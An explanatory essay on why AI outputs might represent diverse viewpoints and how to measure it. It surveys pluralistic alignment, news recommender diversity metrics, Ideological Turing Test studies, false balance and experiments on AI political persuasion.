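# What viewpoint diversity in AI outputs is for, and how to measure it

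## What viewpoint diversity means for an AI, and four things it might be for

AI outputs have viewpoint diversity when they reflect more than one of the positions people hold on a contested question. A question is contested when people disagree about it and the evidence does not settle it, as with abortion or the taxation of wealth. A viewpoint is a position on such a question together with the reasons its holders give for it. The definition includes reasons because people often hold the same position for different reasons. If one person supports a wealth tax to pay for hospitals and another supports it to weaken the political power of the rich, a reader told only that "some people support it" does not learn either viewpoint.

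An imaginary town asks its residents whether to lower the voting age to 16. Sixty per cent say yes, 30 per cent say no, and 10 per cent say yes but only for local elections. A resident then asks an AI model the same question. The model might argue for yes, set out all three positions or, if asked, make the case an opponent would make. It might also give the next resident a different answer. People who want AI models to show diverse viewpoints could mean any of these behaviours, and they want diversity for at least four reasons: to help readers understand views they do not hold, to make influence on opinion effective or fair, to let people find their own views voiced, and to help groups decide better.

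### Why a model can give one answer or many

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. It writes by picking a fragment at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The same question can therefore produce different answers.

The probabilities come from training in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents such as news articles, computer code and forum arguments continue. *The persona selection model*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete and notes that predicting dialogue accurately requires simulating the people who speak in it. A pretrained model can therefore continue a speech by a socialist or a libertarian. Post-training then refines one simulated character, the Assistant, whose replies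 people see in a chat.

Post-training is also where one answer can crowd out the rest. In a common version, developers reward the responses that human raters prefer, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained behaviour. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write out the solution to that problem:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) × exp(β · r(x, y))

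Here x is the question, y an answer, r the reward, and β a number that grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose two answers start equally likely, and the raters' preferences give one a reward 0.1 higher. With β at 10, the favoured answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 50, it becomes about 148 times as likely, so a slight majority among the raters can lead the model to give that answer almost every time it gives one of the two.

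It is less clear how much of the sameness post-training creates. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that answers to open-ended questions already resemble each other strongly after the first step of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers. Pretrained models also converge on preferred answers under certain prompts. If that is right, post-training partly exposes an existing tendency. Whatever the cause, someone assessing diversity may find it within one response, only across many responses to the same question, or only when a user asks for a particular perspective.

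### Four aims

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill makes the classic case for hearing views one does not hold. He argues that in morals, religion and politics, unlike in geometry, where all the argument is on one side, the truth depends on a balance between two sets of conflicting reasons. Someone who cannot refute the other side's reasons, or does not even know them, has no ground for preferring either opinion and ought to suspend judgement: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill thinks it is not enough to hear one's own teachers summarise and refute the opposing arguments. He wants people to hear those arguments from someone who believes them, "in their most plausible and persuasive form", and where a truth has no opponents, he wants someone to imagine them.

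Mill also considers the reply that ordinary people can leave objections to the experts. He answers that even experts cannot know their replies are adequate unless objectors speak freely, and that a doctrine nobody disputes decays into a few phrases learned by rote. An AI model fits awkwardly with Mill's demand for sincere opponents, because nobody who holds the view is making the argument. But Mill also allows for a devil's advocate, which suggests that sincerity matters to him largely as a way of hearing the argument at full strength. The understanding aim requires readers to become able to state accurately a view they do not hold, and the reasons for it.

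Mill took the method from Cicero, a lawyer who studied his adversary's case at least as hard as his own in order to win. Knowing many viewpoints helps with persuasion because a campaigner who knows why different people resist a proposal can offer each of them a different argument. Others value diversity as a way of keeping influence fair. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) collect the main worries about AI models that sway large numbers of people. The influence might tilt political support towards one side or pull beliefs away from the truth. It might also work by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, so that they no longer shape their own views. Hewitt and colleagues do not treat all influence as harmful, since a person who changes their mind after learning the details of a complex policy may well have benefited. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model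 Spec* sets a related goal for the company's models, which is to answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting an agenda.

Including more viewpoints solves only part of this problem. It guards against a political tilt, but an answer can present both sides and support each with a false statistic.

The argument for voice comes from theories of political representation. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, applies several theories of democracy to the algorithms that choose which articles a reader sees. In participatory theories, citizens can take part in public life only if they know one another's concerns, so the media must represent "all significant interests in society", a phrase Helberger takes from the media scholar James Curran. These interests include parties, religious groups, professional bodies and civil society. Critical theories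 go further and may privilege marginalised voices.

Helberger cites a rival view from the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn, who held that it is essential for everything worth saying to be said, but not for everyone to speak. If Meiklejohn is right, one good statement of an argument is enough, whoever makes it. Voice also requires that the people who hold the view recognise the statement as theirs. They may not recognise an outsider's careful summary, for instance if it translates a religious objection into secular terms.

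Deliberative theories of democracy offer an argument for the last aim, collective decision-making. They rest on the claim that people form their political preferences in discussion rather than arriving with them settled. In a passage that Helberger quotes, the political theorist Bernard Manin writes that deliberation needs "not only multiple but conflicting points of view". Manin adds that people cannot deliberate on every idea, so someone has to filter them. A group making a decision may need fewer viewpoints than its members would like to see voiced. The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, puts the theory into practice. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and answers the survey again.

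A separate argument is that viewpoint diversity improves the quality of decisions. In a manifesto on diversity in news recommendation, Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) cite psychological research in which exposure to diverse viewpoints and backgrounds helped critical thinking and problem solving. However, a group may have to give up some accuracy to make a decision more acceptable, or the reverse.

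### Three forms of pluralism

Computer scientists started instead by describing what a diverse model would do. Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI models serve people whose values and opinions differ. In *Position*, a roadmap for that research, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave the field much of its vocabulary, including the names of three forms of pluralism.

Overton pluralism borrows from political science the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Let R be the set of all pairs of a question and a reasonable answer to it. The window for a question x is

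W(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ R }

and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x). A single response can meet the definition by combining all the reasonable answers. The equals sign is strict in both directions, so a response fails if it omits a reasonable answer and also if it includes an unreasonable one. Coverage, the share of the viewpoints in a reference set that a response represents, registers only the omissions.

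In the town, an Overton-pluralistic response would present "yes", "no" and "local elections only" if 10 per cent support is enough to make an answer reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that researchers poll people and set a minimum level of support. Somebody has to choose that level, and a poor choice leads to false balance. Because of the "or" in the definition of a reasonable answer, a view with many adherents and little evidence can also count as reasonable.

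Steerable pluralism is the ability to take a given perspective faithfully when asked. For a question x and an attribute a, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a value, the model's response M(x, a) must be consistent with a. The resident could ask for the case against a lower voting age and get the case that opponents actually make. Sorensen and colleagues want this because a model that its developers have aligned too closely with one outlook is of little use to people who do not share it. They cite research in which many models leaned male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. The danger is that asking for a perspective as broad as a nationality can produce a stereotype.

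Steerability is also easy to damage. Dierking and colleagues took everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, each matching one end of a cultural scale such as individualism against collectivism, and trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one end. When the training used example answers, the models soon picked that end by default on nearly all the questions held back for testing. With more training, they also became worse at picking the opposite end when a prompt instructed them to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which option matched the requested perspective; only a small share looked like refusal. Extra training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. The experiment isolates one mechanism and does not measure any commercial model, since those go through post-training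 with many objectives at once. It does show that a model's default and its steerability can change independently, so testing the default does not measure steerability.

Distributional pluralism is a property of many responses. It requires a reference population, the people whose views define what the model should match. For a reference population G, the model gives each answer as often as G does:

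P_M(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x)

If 100 residents each put the town's question to such a model, about 60 would get "yes", about 30 "no" and about 10 "local elections only", so each would see only one position. Sorensen and colleagues have in mind using the model to stand in for a population, as when researchers try out a survey on simulated respondents. They also tested how post-training affects the match between model and human answers to surveys of opinion and personality. They measured this with Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Nearly every post-trained model was further from the human answers than its pretrained counterpart. For Google's Gemma 7B and respondents in the United States, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52.

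A model can match a population's overall opinion while making large errors about the groups within it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly puts overall support for A at 50 per cent, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

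Success at one form of viewpoint diversity does not carry over to another, and may reduce it. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 short questions on controversial topics to Meta's Llama 2, five times each, before and after post-training. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into yes, no, both and other. The pretrained model mostly took a side, and its answers varied more between repetitions. The post-trained model gave both sides much more often, and did so consistently. Post-training had made it more Overton-pluralistic and less distributionally pluralistic. The "both" category is coarse, since it includes responses that state two positions with hardly any reasons.

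Researchers have mainly studied the forms of pluralism that are easier to check against survey data. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a form of pluralism and a human reference precisely enough to classify. Some of the 29 were counted more than once, giving 38 classifications: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton.

In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues also give five reasons for pluralism in general: people need to customise AI systems; treating disagreement as information instead of noise has technical benefits; general-purpose systems need testing against many objectives and many kinds of user; many societies value pluralism for its own sake; and AI systems should reflect human diversity. Bracketed cross-references link most of these reasons to a form of pluralism or a type of benchmark, but Sorensen and colleagues do not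 argue that a reason calls for only that form. For example, an early passage connects better deliberation with Overton pluralism, a later one lists deliberative discourse among the uses of steerable pluralism, and both cite the same work by Landemore and Page. Similarly, they link reflecting human diversity to distributional pluralism, but when they define distributional pluralism, they justify it by its use in simulations and survey design.

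The proposal in the roadmap that comes nearest to collective decision-making is a type of benchmark. In a "jury-pluralistic" benchmark each of n jurors gives a response a score j_i, and a welfare function combines the scores. One family of such functions has a single parameter, α:

w_α = ( (1/n) Σ j_i^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 this is the plain average. As α grows, the result approaches the score of the least satisfied juror. Suppose three jurors give one statement 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first statement is more divisive but has the higher average, 6.3 to 5.7, while the second has the higher lowest score, 5 to 1. The mathematics does not determine which statement is better for the group.

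### Measuring the text and measuring its readers

An output metric is a score that an evaluator computes from the text, such as the number of viewpoints it contains or its coverage. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) describes a metric that extracts perspectives from long texts by models and by people and compares how many each contains. An LLM judge, a language model that scores responses in place of human raters, often does the counting, as GPT-4 did for Lake and colleagues. What counts as a viewpoint varies with the method. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (Polimeno, Reuver and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier studies that separated viewpoints on immigration by whether a text names a problem, or by its stance and sentiment, which capture its position and tone but not its reasons.

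An effect metric uses data on people who read or use the text. Hewitt and colleagues, for example, recorded people's opinions on policy proposals before and after a conversation with an AI model. Other effect metrics would measure whether readers can explain an opponent's view, or whether a group reached a better decision.

Output metrics are easy to compute and repeat, and for a simulated survey only the output matters. For understanding, persuasion and collective decision-making, they are proxies, because those aims concern what people come to know, believe or decide. A response can include every viewpoint in the Overton window, and its reader may still be unable to repeat any of them. Voice depends more directly on the text, but only the people concerned can say whether they recognise themselves in it. Benchmarks serve different aims, and a valid score for one aim may be poor evidence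 about another.

### The precedent in news recommendation

News researchers faced this problem some years before the roadmap appeared. Programmers had many formulas for how varied a list of articles was, and media scholars had many accounts of why variety mattered, but little connected the two. Helberger proposed judging a recommender by the theory of democracy it serves. Her article develops liberal, participatory and deliberative models and briefly discusses a critical one. Later work includes all four.

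In the liberal model, citizens decide for themselves what to read. Watching only cat videos is acceptable if they choose to, and a filter bubble may even be an "expertise bubble" that lets a specialist go deeper. In the participatory model, citizens owe the community some attention to politics, and a recommender might nudge a reader of celebrity news towards political news. In the deliberative model, a recommender sets challenging views side by side, preferably in a rational tone. In the critical model, it gives room to marginalised people and to anger and provocation, on the ground that civility can make marginalised people harder to hear.

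Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, derived five metrics from the four models:

- Calibration compares the topics or style of the recommended articles with those of the articles the reader chose in the past. The formula is Σ r(c) log( r(c) / q(c) ), where r(c) is the share of category c in the reader's history and q(c) its share in the recommendations. A score of 0 is a perfect match.
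- Fragmentation rises as different readers see fewer of the same news stories. For two readers it is 1 minus the overlap between their ranked lists, with more weight on the top of each list. The final score averages this over all pairs of readers.
- Activation is the emotional intensity of the recommended articles minus that of all available articles, divided by two. Software that rates how positive or negative a text is supplies the intensities.
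- Representation uses the same formula as calibration to compare the opinions in the recommendations with a target mix of opinions.
- Alternative voices is (q⁺/p⁺) / (q⁻/p⁻). The numerator divides mentions of people from minority groups in the recommendations by their mentions in all available articles, and the denominator does the same for everyone else. A score of 1 is parity.

The target values for these metrics depend on the model of democracy. A dash means that Vrijenhoek and colleagues set no target for that metric in their overview, though elsewhere in the text they call for low fragmentation under the critical model.

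| Model | Calibration, topic | Calibration, style | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Close match | Close match | High | – | – | – |
| Participatory | Loose match | Close match | Low | Medium | Reflects society | Medium |
| Deliberative | – | – | Low | Low | Equal shares | – |
| Critical | – | – | – | High | Inverts society | High |

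High fragmentation is therefore a success for a liberal recommender, whose readers have each followed their own interests, and a failure for a participatory or deliberative one, whose readers no longer share a public agenda. Representation is calculated with the same formula each time, but the target depends on the kind of recommender. Suppose 80 per cent of the available opinions favour a policy and 20 per cent oppose it, and a recommender shows its readers exactly that mix. The same articles then score a perfect 0 against the participatory target, which mirrors the available opinions, 0.22 against the deliberative target of equal shares, and 0.83 against the critical target, which reverses the shares.

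These metrics measure only outputs, a limitation Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge. They have no direct way to measure how an article affects its reader, so for activation they assume that emotional text produces similar emotions in readers, and that those emotions make people readier to act. Alternative voices counts a mention of a minority group even when the mention is hostile, which makes it a doubtful measure of voice. To measure fragmentation, a computer first has to work out which articles cover the same story. Polimeno and colleagues tested ways of doing this on 1,394 articles about ten news events. Grouping articles by meaning worked substantially better than the earlier method based on word counts, but low fragmentation, which participatory and deliberative recommenders aim for, remained hard to detect.

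*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) also challenges the list of models, objecting that this literature leans on liberal and deliberative theories and neglects agonism, which treats conflict as a permanent and valuable part of politics. Vrijenhoek and colleagues hold that no model is inherently better than another and leave the choice to each media company. Bernstein and colleagues likewise say there is no single gold-standard measure of diversity, and warn that maximising an arbitrary one can fragment and polarise the supply of news.

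A news recommender selects from existing articles, and most of the metrics compare its selection with that pool, even when the pool is biased. A language model writes its own text, so there is no such pool to compare it with. Whoever evaluates it has to choose a reference population and find out what its members think. The imaginary town's survey does this for positions on the voting age. For viewpoints, the town would also have to ask its residents for their reasons.

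## Understanding the other side: the Ideological Turing Test

An evaluator can test whether someone understands a view they reject by asking them to argue for it and having people who hold the view judge the result. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this in 2011 as the Ideological Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. In the imaginary town, a resident who opposes letting 16-year-olds vote would argue for it as a supporter might. The evaluator would mix that text with statements from real supporters, remove the names and show them all to other supporters. If they accept the resident's text as readily as the real supporters' statements, the resident passes.

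### How well people do unaided

In *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025), Brand, Brady and Stafford ran the test in Britain on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of each topic. Each writer imagined chatting with someone on their own side and gave three reasons that person might offer, then did the same for the other side. The researchers put all the arguments into the first person and cut sarcastic remarks that might have revealed a writer's side. Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side of each topic, then each rated how strongly they agreed with 60 arguments, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten people from each side rated each argument, without knowing which side its writer was on.

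Brand and colleagues set two criteria for passing before collecting the data. An imitation passes the absolute criterion when a holder of the view rates it 6 ("agree") or 7 ("strongly agree"). It passes the relative criterion when its rating is at least the average that holders of the view gave to genuine arguments, rounded to the nearest whole point.

| Writer | Writing as | Genuine arguments, mean rating | Imitations, mean rating | Pass, absolute | Pass, relative |
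|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Non-vegan | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegan | Vegan | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| For vaccines | Against vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Against vaccines | For vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Brexit Leaver | Remainer | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Brexit Remainer | Leaver | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

The percentages are of arguments, not people, so one writer could pass with one reason and fail with two. In every row, the imitations scored a little below the genuine arguments on average. In the first row, non-vegans were lukewarm even about other non-vegans' reasons, which makes vegans look like poor imitators under the absolute criterion. The relative criterion corrects for this, but it lowers the pass mark to 4, "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's argument could pass without any non-vegan agreeing with it.

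Brand and colleagues asked for reasons that a person might give, not for good reasons, so a writer who knows only the most popular arguments for a view can do well on their test. Mill, by contrast, wanted people to know the opposing case at its strongest.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an American version that used longer statements and a real-or-fake verdict. The 2019 study randomly assigned 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to one party or the other, so about half of them were pretending. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 partisans then judged 16 statements each and did no better than chance, even with statements from their own party. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates. A statistical model could tell real from fake about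 70 per cent of the time, so the imitations differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed.

Neither version let the judges ask questions, and questioning might expose a shallow imitation. Results may also depend on the topic. Experimental History cites a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

### Does understanding opponents make people think better of them?

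Before the writing task, Brand and colleagues asked the writers on veganism and Brexit what they thought of their opponents. Those who went on to pass the test thought better of their opponents than those who failed. The difference was small on Brexit, where 41 per cent of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, against 38 per cent of those who failed. It was larger on veganism, where 70 per cent of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were immoral, against 44 per cent of those who failed. But the veganism gap almost vanishes under the relative criterion, at 58 against 56 per cent, so much of it probably arose because non-vegans found the absolute criterion easier to meet.

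These are correlations, so understanding may make people more charitable, or charitable people may try harder to present an opponent's case. Contact with the other side could also produce both understanding and charity, but Brand and colleagues found that writers who said they often read about the topic, or often discussed it with people who disagreed, were no more likely to pass.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, turned the test into a game and looked for changes in the players. Their 203 American students either debated an issue such as abortion by anonymous chat or wrote a statement about it, and argued either their own side or the opposite one. Each debate paired two students who agreed on the issue, and one of them argued the opposite side. They prepared for 25 minutes and then debated for 25. Fellow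 participants judged who argued best and who was pretending. Students earned the main bonus only if the judges found them both persuasive and sincere.

Arguing the opposite side reduced animosity at first. Immediately afterwards, about 60 per cent of the students who wrote for the opposite side and around 45 per cent of those who debated for it reported warmer feelings on the issue than before. At a follow-up a median of two weeks later, the share was 38 per cent among the writers and about half among the debaters. Only the debaters' average improvement was still statistically significant.

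The evidence is too weak to conclude that debate has a lasting effect and writing does not. Students were randomly assigned a side to argue, but not whether to debate or write. The debates took place in 2023 and early 2024, and the writing sessions shortly after the November 2024 presidential election. Only 13 students who wrote for the opposite side answered the follow-up. The randomised comparison is between students who argued the opposite side and those who argued their own within the same activity. Among writers, arguing the opposite side produced a detectable advantage in warmth, but only immediately afterwards. The difference among debaters was never detectable.

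Two further results complicate the idea that students warmed to their opponents because they understood them. Students whom the judges found convincing did not warm to their opponents more than the others did. The exercise also changed students' opinions: on a scale from −2 to 2, those who wrote for the opposite side moved 0.91 points towards it and debaters moved 0.61, and most of that shift remained at the follow-up. An exercise adopted to improve understanding may therefore work partly as persuasion.

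Neither study shows that understanding opponents makes people like them more, because Brand and colleagues did not try to change anyone's understanding, and Gamba and colleagues did not measure it before and after. The studies also did not test whether AI text can give people this understanding.

### What people learn from AI text

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool for groups whose members are too alike. The tool transcribes a discussion and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to invent three absent people whom the group's decision would affect, such as the owner of a small local business. Each has a biography, objections and a question for the experts. Nineteen students used the tool for half an hour during a three-day assembly on campus sustainability. Their agreement that they could hear, understand and respect arguments against their own beliefs rose from 5.37 before the assembly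 to 6.00 after its first day, and their empathy towards people who disagreed with them rose from 4.84 to 5.53.

The trial had no control group, and the students had spent the rest of the day in other discussions, so Fulay and Roy do not credit the tool alone. They also did not ask any real business owners whether the invented one represented them. One student worried that such a tool could become a poor substitute for inviting people with different views. This objection is about whether those people get to speak for themselves, and it applies even if the tool helps students understand them.

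Self-ratings are also weak evidence of what people have learned. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. They had seven documents of uneven reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. They could ask a GPT-4o chatbot about the documents during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly varied between these conditions, while their performance varied a great deal.

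Zhi and colleagues measured one-sided reasoning as the difference between the numbers of valid arguments for and against the offer. An essay with five arguments on one side and none on the other scores 5, and an essay with three and two scores 1. Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late averaged 3.42, compared with 4.41 for those who never had it, and both groups made about five arguments. Continuous access also lowered the score, to 3.34, but those participants made fewer arguments. They remembered less than the group without a chatbot, scoring 2.03 out of 7 on recall compared with 2.99, and correctly rated the trustworthiness of fewer documents, 34 per cent compared with 44. With only 10 minutes, late access had no detectable benefit over no chatbot.

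Working alone first and consulting a model afterwards therefore looks promising. Of the 48 people with late access and enough time, eight at first gave only arguments against the offer. They then added an average of about two arguments in favour, which the chatbot had also mentioned. However, they finished their essays with the chatbot still open, so the improvement in balance may be in the essays more than in the writers' own thinking. Zhi and colleagues did not test the participants again later.

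Showing people a wider range of views may not be enough either. Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026), in *How Different, or Different How?*, built a dialogue system that draws on 364 opinions about hunting that people wrote on a debate website. It shows each user five of them and asks questions about each. To choose an opinion, the system sets a maximum distance from the user's own position and picks the one within that limit that adds the most new material. One version measures distance on a single scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). The other records whether an opinion is for, against or neutral on each of five concepts related to hunting, so it can distinguish two opponents of hunting who object to different things.

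Five concepts with three possible stances on each make 15 combinations. The finer version covered 13.7 of them in an average session, and the simpler version covered 11.0. Participants then tried to reconstruct one of the opinions by giving its stance on each concept. They got 48.7 per cent right with the finer version and 43.9 per cent with the simpler one, compared with 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. With 63 participants, the study could detect only a large difference, so a modest benefit remains possible. Participants also did not have to give the reasons behind the stances.

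*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing AI as a teacher. In the study, 500 Democrats and Republicans estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about environmentally friendly consumption. Each participant then talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o, which played such a person, and estimated again. The estimates became more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Democrats improved more, having started with much less accurate estimates. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain might come from answering the same questions twice. The questions also again covered only people's positions, not their reasons.

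The same paper includes randomised studies, but their main outcomes were warmth and behaviour. In one, Democrats who talked to a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 on average, compared with 17 for those who debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot. In a later study, most of this effect had faded within a week. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants argue against their own view with an AI partner. It measures perspective-taking, but through a self-report questionnaire.

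Few known randomised studies have given people AI-written opposing views and then tested what they know about those views. There is therefore little evidence that AI text improves understanding, although people often enjoy the exercise and say it helped.

### A model's grasp of viewpoints and a reader's

Anthropic has stated the goal of having its model Claude pass the Ideological Turing Test, with the model writing the answers. Passing would show that the model can represent a view, but not that its readers could do the same.

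*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models distinguish and interpret differing opinions. GPT-4o rewrote each of 762 short opinions, covering 100 topics from the debate website Kialo, five times in the style of Reddit comments. Twelve models then had to count the distinct opinions in a passage, match a rewritten argument to its original, and decide whether a mixed passage leaned for or against. The best model score was below the human score on every task, at 36 per cent against 44 for counting, 85 against 91 for matching, and 76 against 86 for the overall leaning.

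The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well score higher, so the pattern of errors is more useful than the scores. On the 47 passages where every model miscounted, over 70 per cent of the answers were too high, because the models counted rewordings of one opinion as separate opinions. An LLM judge that made the same mistake would overstate the diversity of a repetitive response. People agreed with the reference count less than half the time, which suggests that the number of viewpoints in a text is itself debatable.

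How much readers learn also depends on more than the model's accuracy. The Republican chatbot that Lira Luttges and colleagues used was less favourable to green products than real Republicans, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Democrats' own guesses were off by about 1.5 standard deviations in the same direction, so the chatbot could improve them despite its inaccuracy. A more accurate model might teach less if its readers were already well informed or did not remember what it wrote, and high coverage does not guarantee learning either.

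### False balance

An answer creates false balance when it gives positions a more equal standing than the evidence or the number of supporters warrants. If the AI model in the imaginary town gives one paragraph each to "yes", "no" and "local elections only", it covers every position, but a reader may conclude that a third of the town holds each one, when the real shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

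Whether to require vaccination is contested, but the debate includes factual claims about safety, and the evidence on those claims may favor one side heavily. Giving each side a paragraph of equal length can suggest that experts are evenly divided. Reporting how many people hold each view would not correct that impression, because a popular view can have weak evidence.

Someone can pass the Ideological Turing Test by voicing a view convincingly, without knowing how common that view is. Experimental History cites research in which Democrats underestimated how many Republicans think sexism exists, and Republicans overestimated how many Democrats want open borders. Yet members of both parties could impersonate each other.

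A single example can also distort a reader's idea of a whole group. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, randomly assigned 1,983 American adults to talk with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. Among people whose chatbot agreed with them, those told it belonged to the other party came to see that party as about 11 points closer to their own position than those told it belonged to their own party. But the researchers had assigned the chatbot's opinion regardless of what real members of that party thought. They measured how far apart people believed the parties to be, not whether those beliefs had become more accurate. The effect was no longer detectable when they asked again at least four weeks later.

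Some metrics reward false balance. The score that Zhi and colleagues used for one-sided reasoning is lowest when an essay has equal numbers of arguments on each side, even if one side has more good arguments. The equal-shares target for deliberative news recommenders has a similar effect. A better answer can state a minority view at full strength, then say how many people hold it (one resident in ten, for example) and describe the evidence for it. An evaluator can then ask readers to estimate how many people hold each view and how strong the evidence is, and compare their estimates with surveys and expert reviews.

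### An experiment for the understanding aim

The experiment should use topics on which people do badly without help, because the test cannot show improvement in someone who already passes. In the data from Brand and colleagues, non-vegans writing as vegans scored only 0.19 points below the genuine arguments, while opponents of vaccines writing as supporters scored 0.75 below, so the vaccine topic leaves more room for improvement.

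Researchers would then randomly assign participants to one of three groups. The first reads an AI-written case for the view they reject, the second an AI answer that sets out several views, and the third an unrelated text of the same length that no AI wrote. Comparing the first two groups is essential, since one good statement of the opposing case might teach as much about it as a survey of every position. The researchers take the text away, and each participant writes the case for the view they reject. People who hold that view rate these attempts mixed with genuine statements, without knowing which is which. For each group g, the score is

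U_g = (mean rating of the group's imitations) − (mean rating of genuine statements)

A score of 0 means that the imitations did as well as text by people who hold the view. The effect of the multi-sided answer is U_multi − U_none. If the group without AI text scores −0.75 and the multi-sided group scores −0.45, the effect is 0.30, which is 40 per cent of the gap between −0.75 and 0.

Several additions would make the result harder to misread. Participants could answer an objection as someone who holds the view would, which is harder to do by repeating remembered phrases. They should also estimate how many people hold each view and how strong the evidence for it is, to check for false balance. Recording their own opinions before and after reading would show whether the text had also persuaded them.

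A retest about a month later, with new judges and no access to AI text, would show whether the knowledge lasts. Warmth faded in the chatbot studies, so this is worth checking, although knowledge may last longer than feelings. The experiment also has to be large. Each group needs roughly 16/d² people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups. A small effect of 0.2 would take about 400 people per group, or 1,200 across the three groups, plus extra to allow for dropouts.

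Judging would add to the cost, since Brand and colleagues needed twice as many raters as writers. An LLM judge would be cheaper, but ChatGPT judged 48 statements from the American study in May 2024 and accepted fakes even more readily than people did. A newer model might do better, but researchers would first have to check its judgments against those of people who hold the view.

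## Changing minds: DeliberationBench and experiments on AI persuasion

Diverse viewpoints can help someone persuade more people, or help people resist one-sided persuasion. In the imaginary town, campaigners for votes at 16 might choose the argument most likely to move each audience, telling parents that early voting builds a lifelong habit and working teenagers that they already pay tax. A chatbot that aims to be fair would give both audiences the same account of the arguments for and against. An evaluator can measure both uses by the change in what people believe or support. The campaigners want as large a change as possible. The chatbot's developer may also welcome some change, but it is hard to say which kind.

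### Fitting the argument to the listener

Tailoring political messages to individuals has so far added little to their effect. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 wrote using data about each reader were persuasive, but not detectably more persuasive than messages it wrote without the data. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for customised messages.

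*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods of personalisation. Some models had the participant's age, gender, party and explanation of their opinion. Personalisation added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale.

Much of the tailoring to the user may already happen in conversation, since even a model that knows nothing about its user can answer the objections the user raises. In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, while a conversation with it moved opinion by about 9. But Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from interaction, so this explanation remains unproven.

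### How far one conversation moves opinion

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, and rated the statement again. After conversations of about nine minutes, their final ratings differed by an average of 9.4 points from those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

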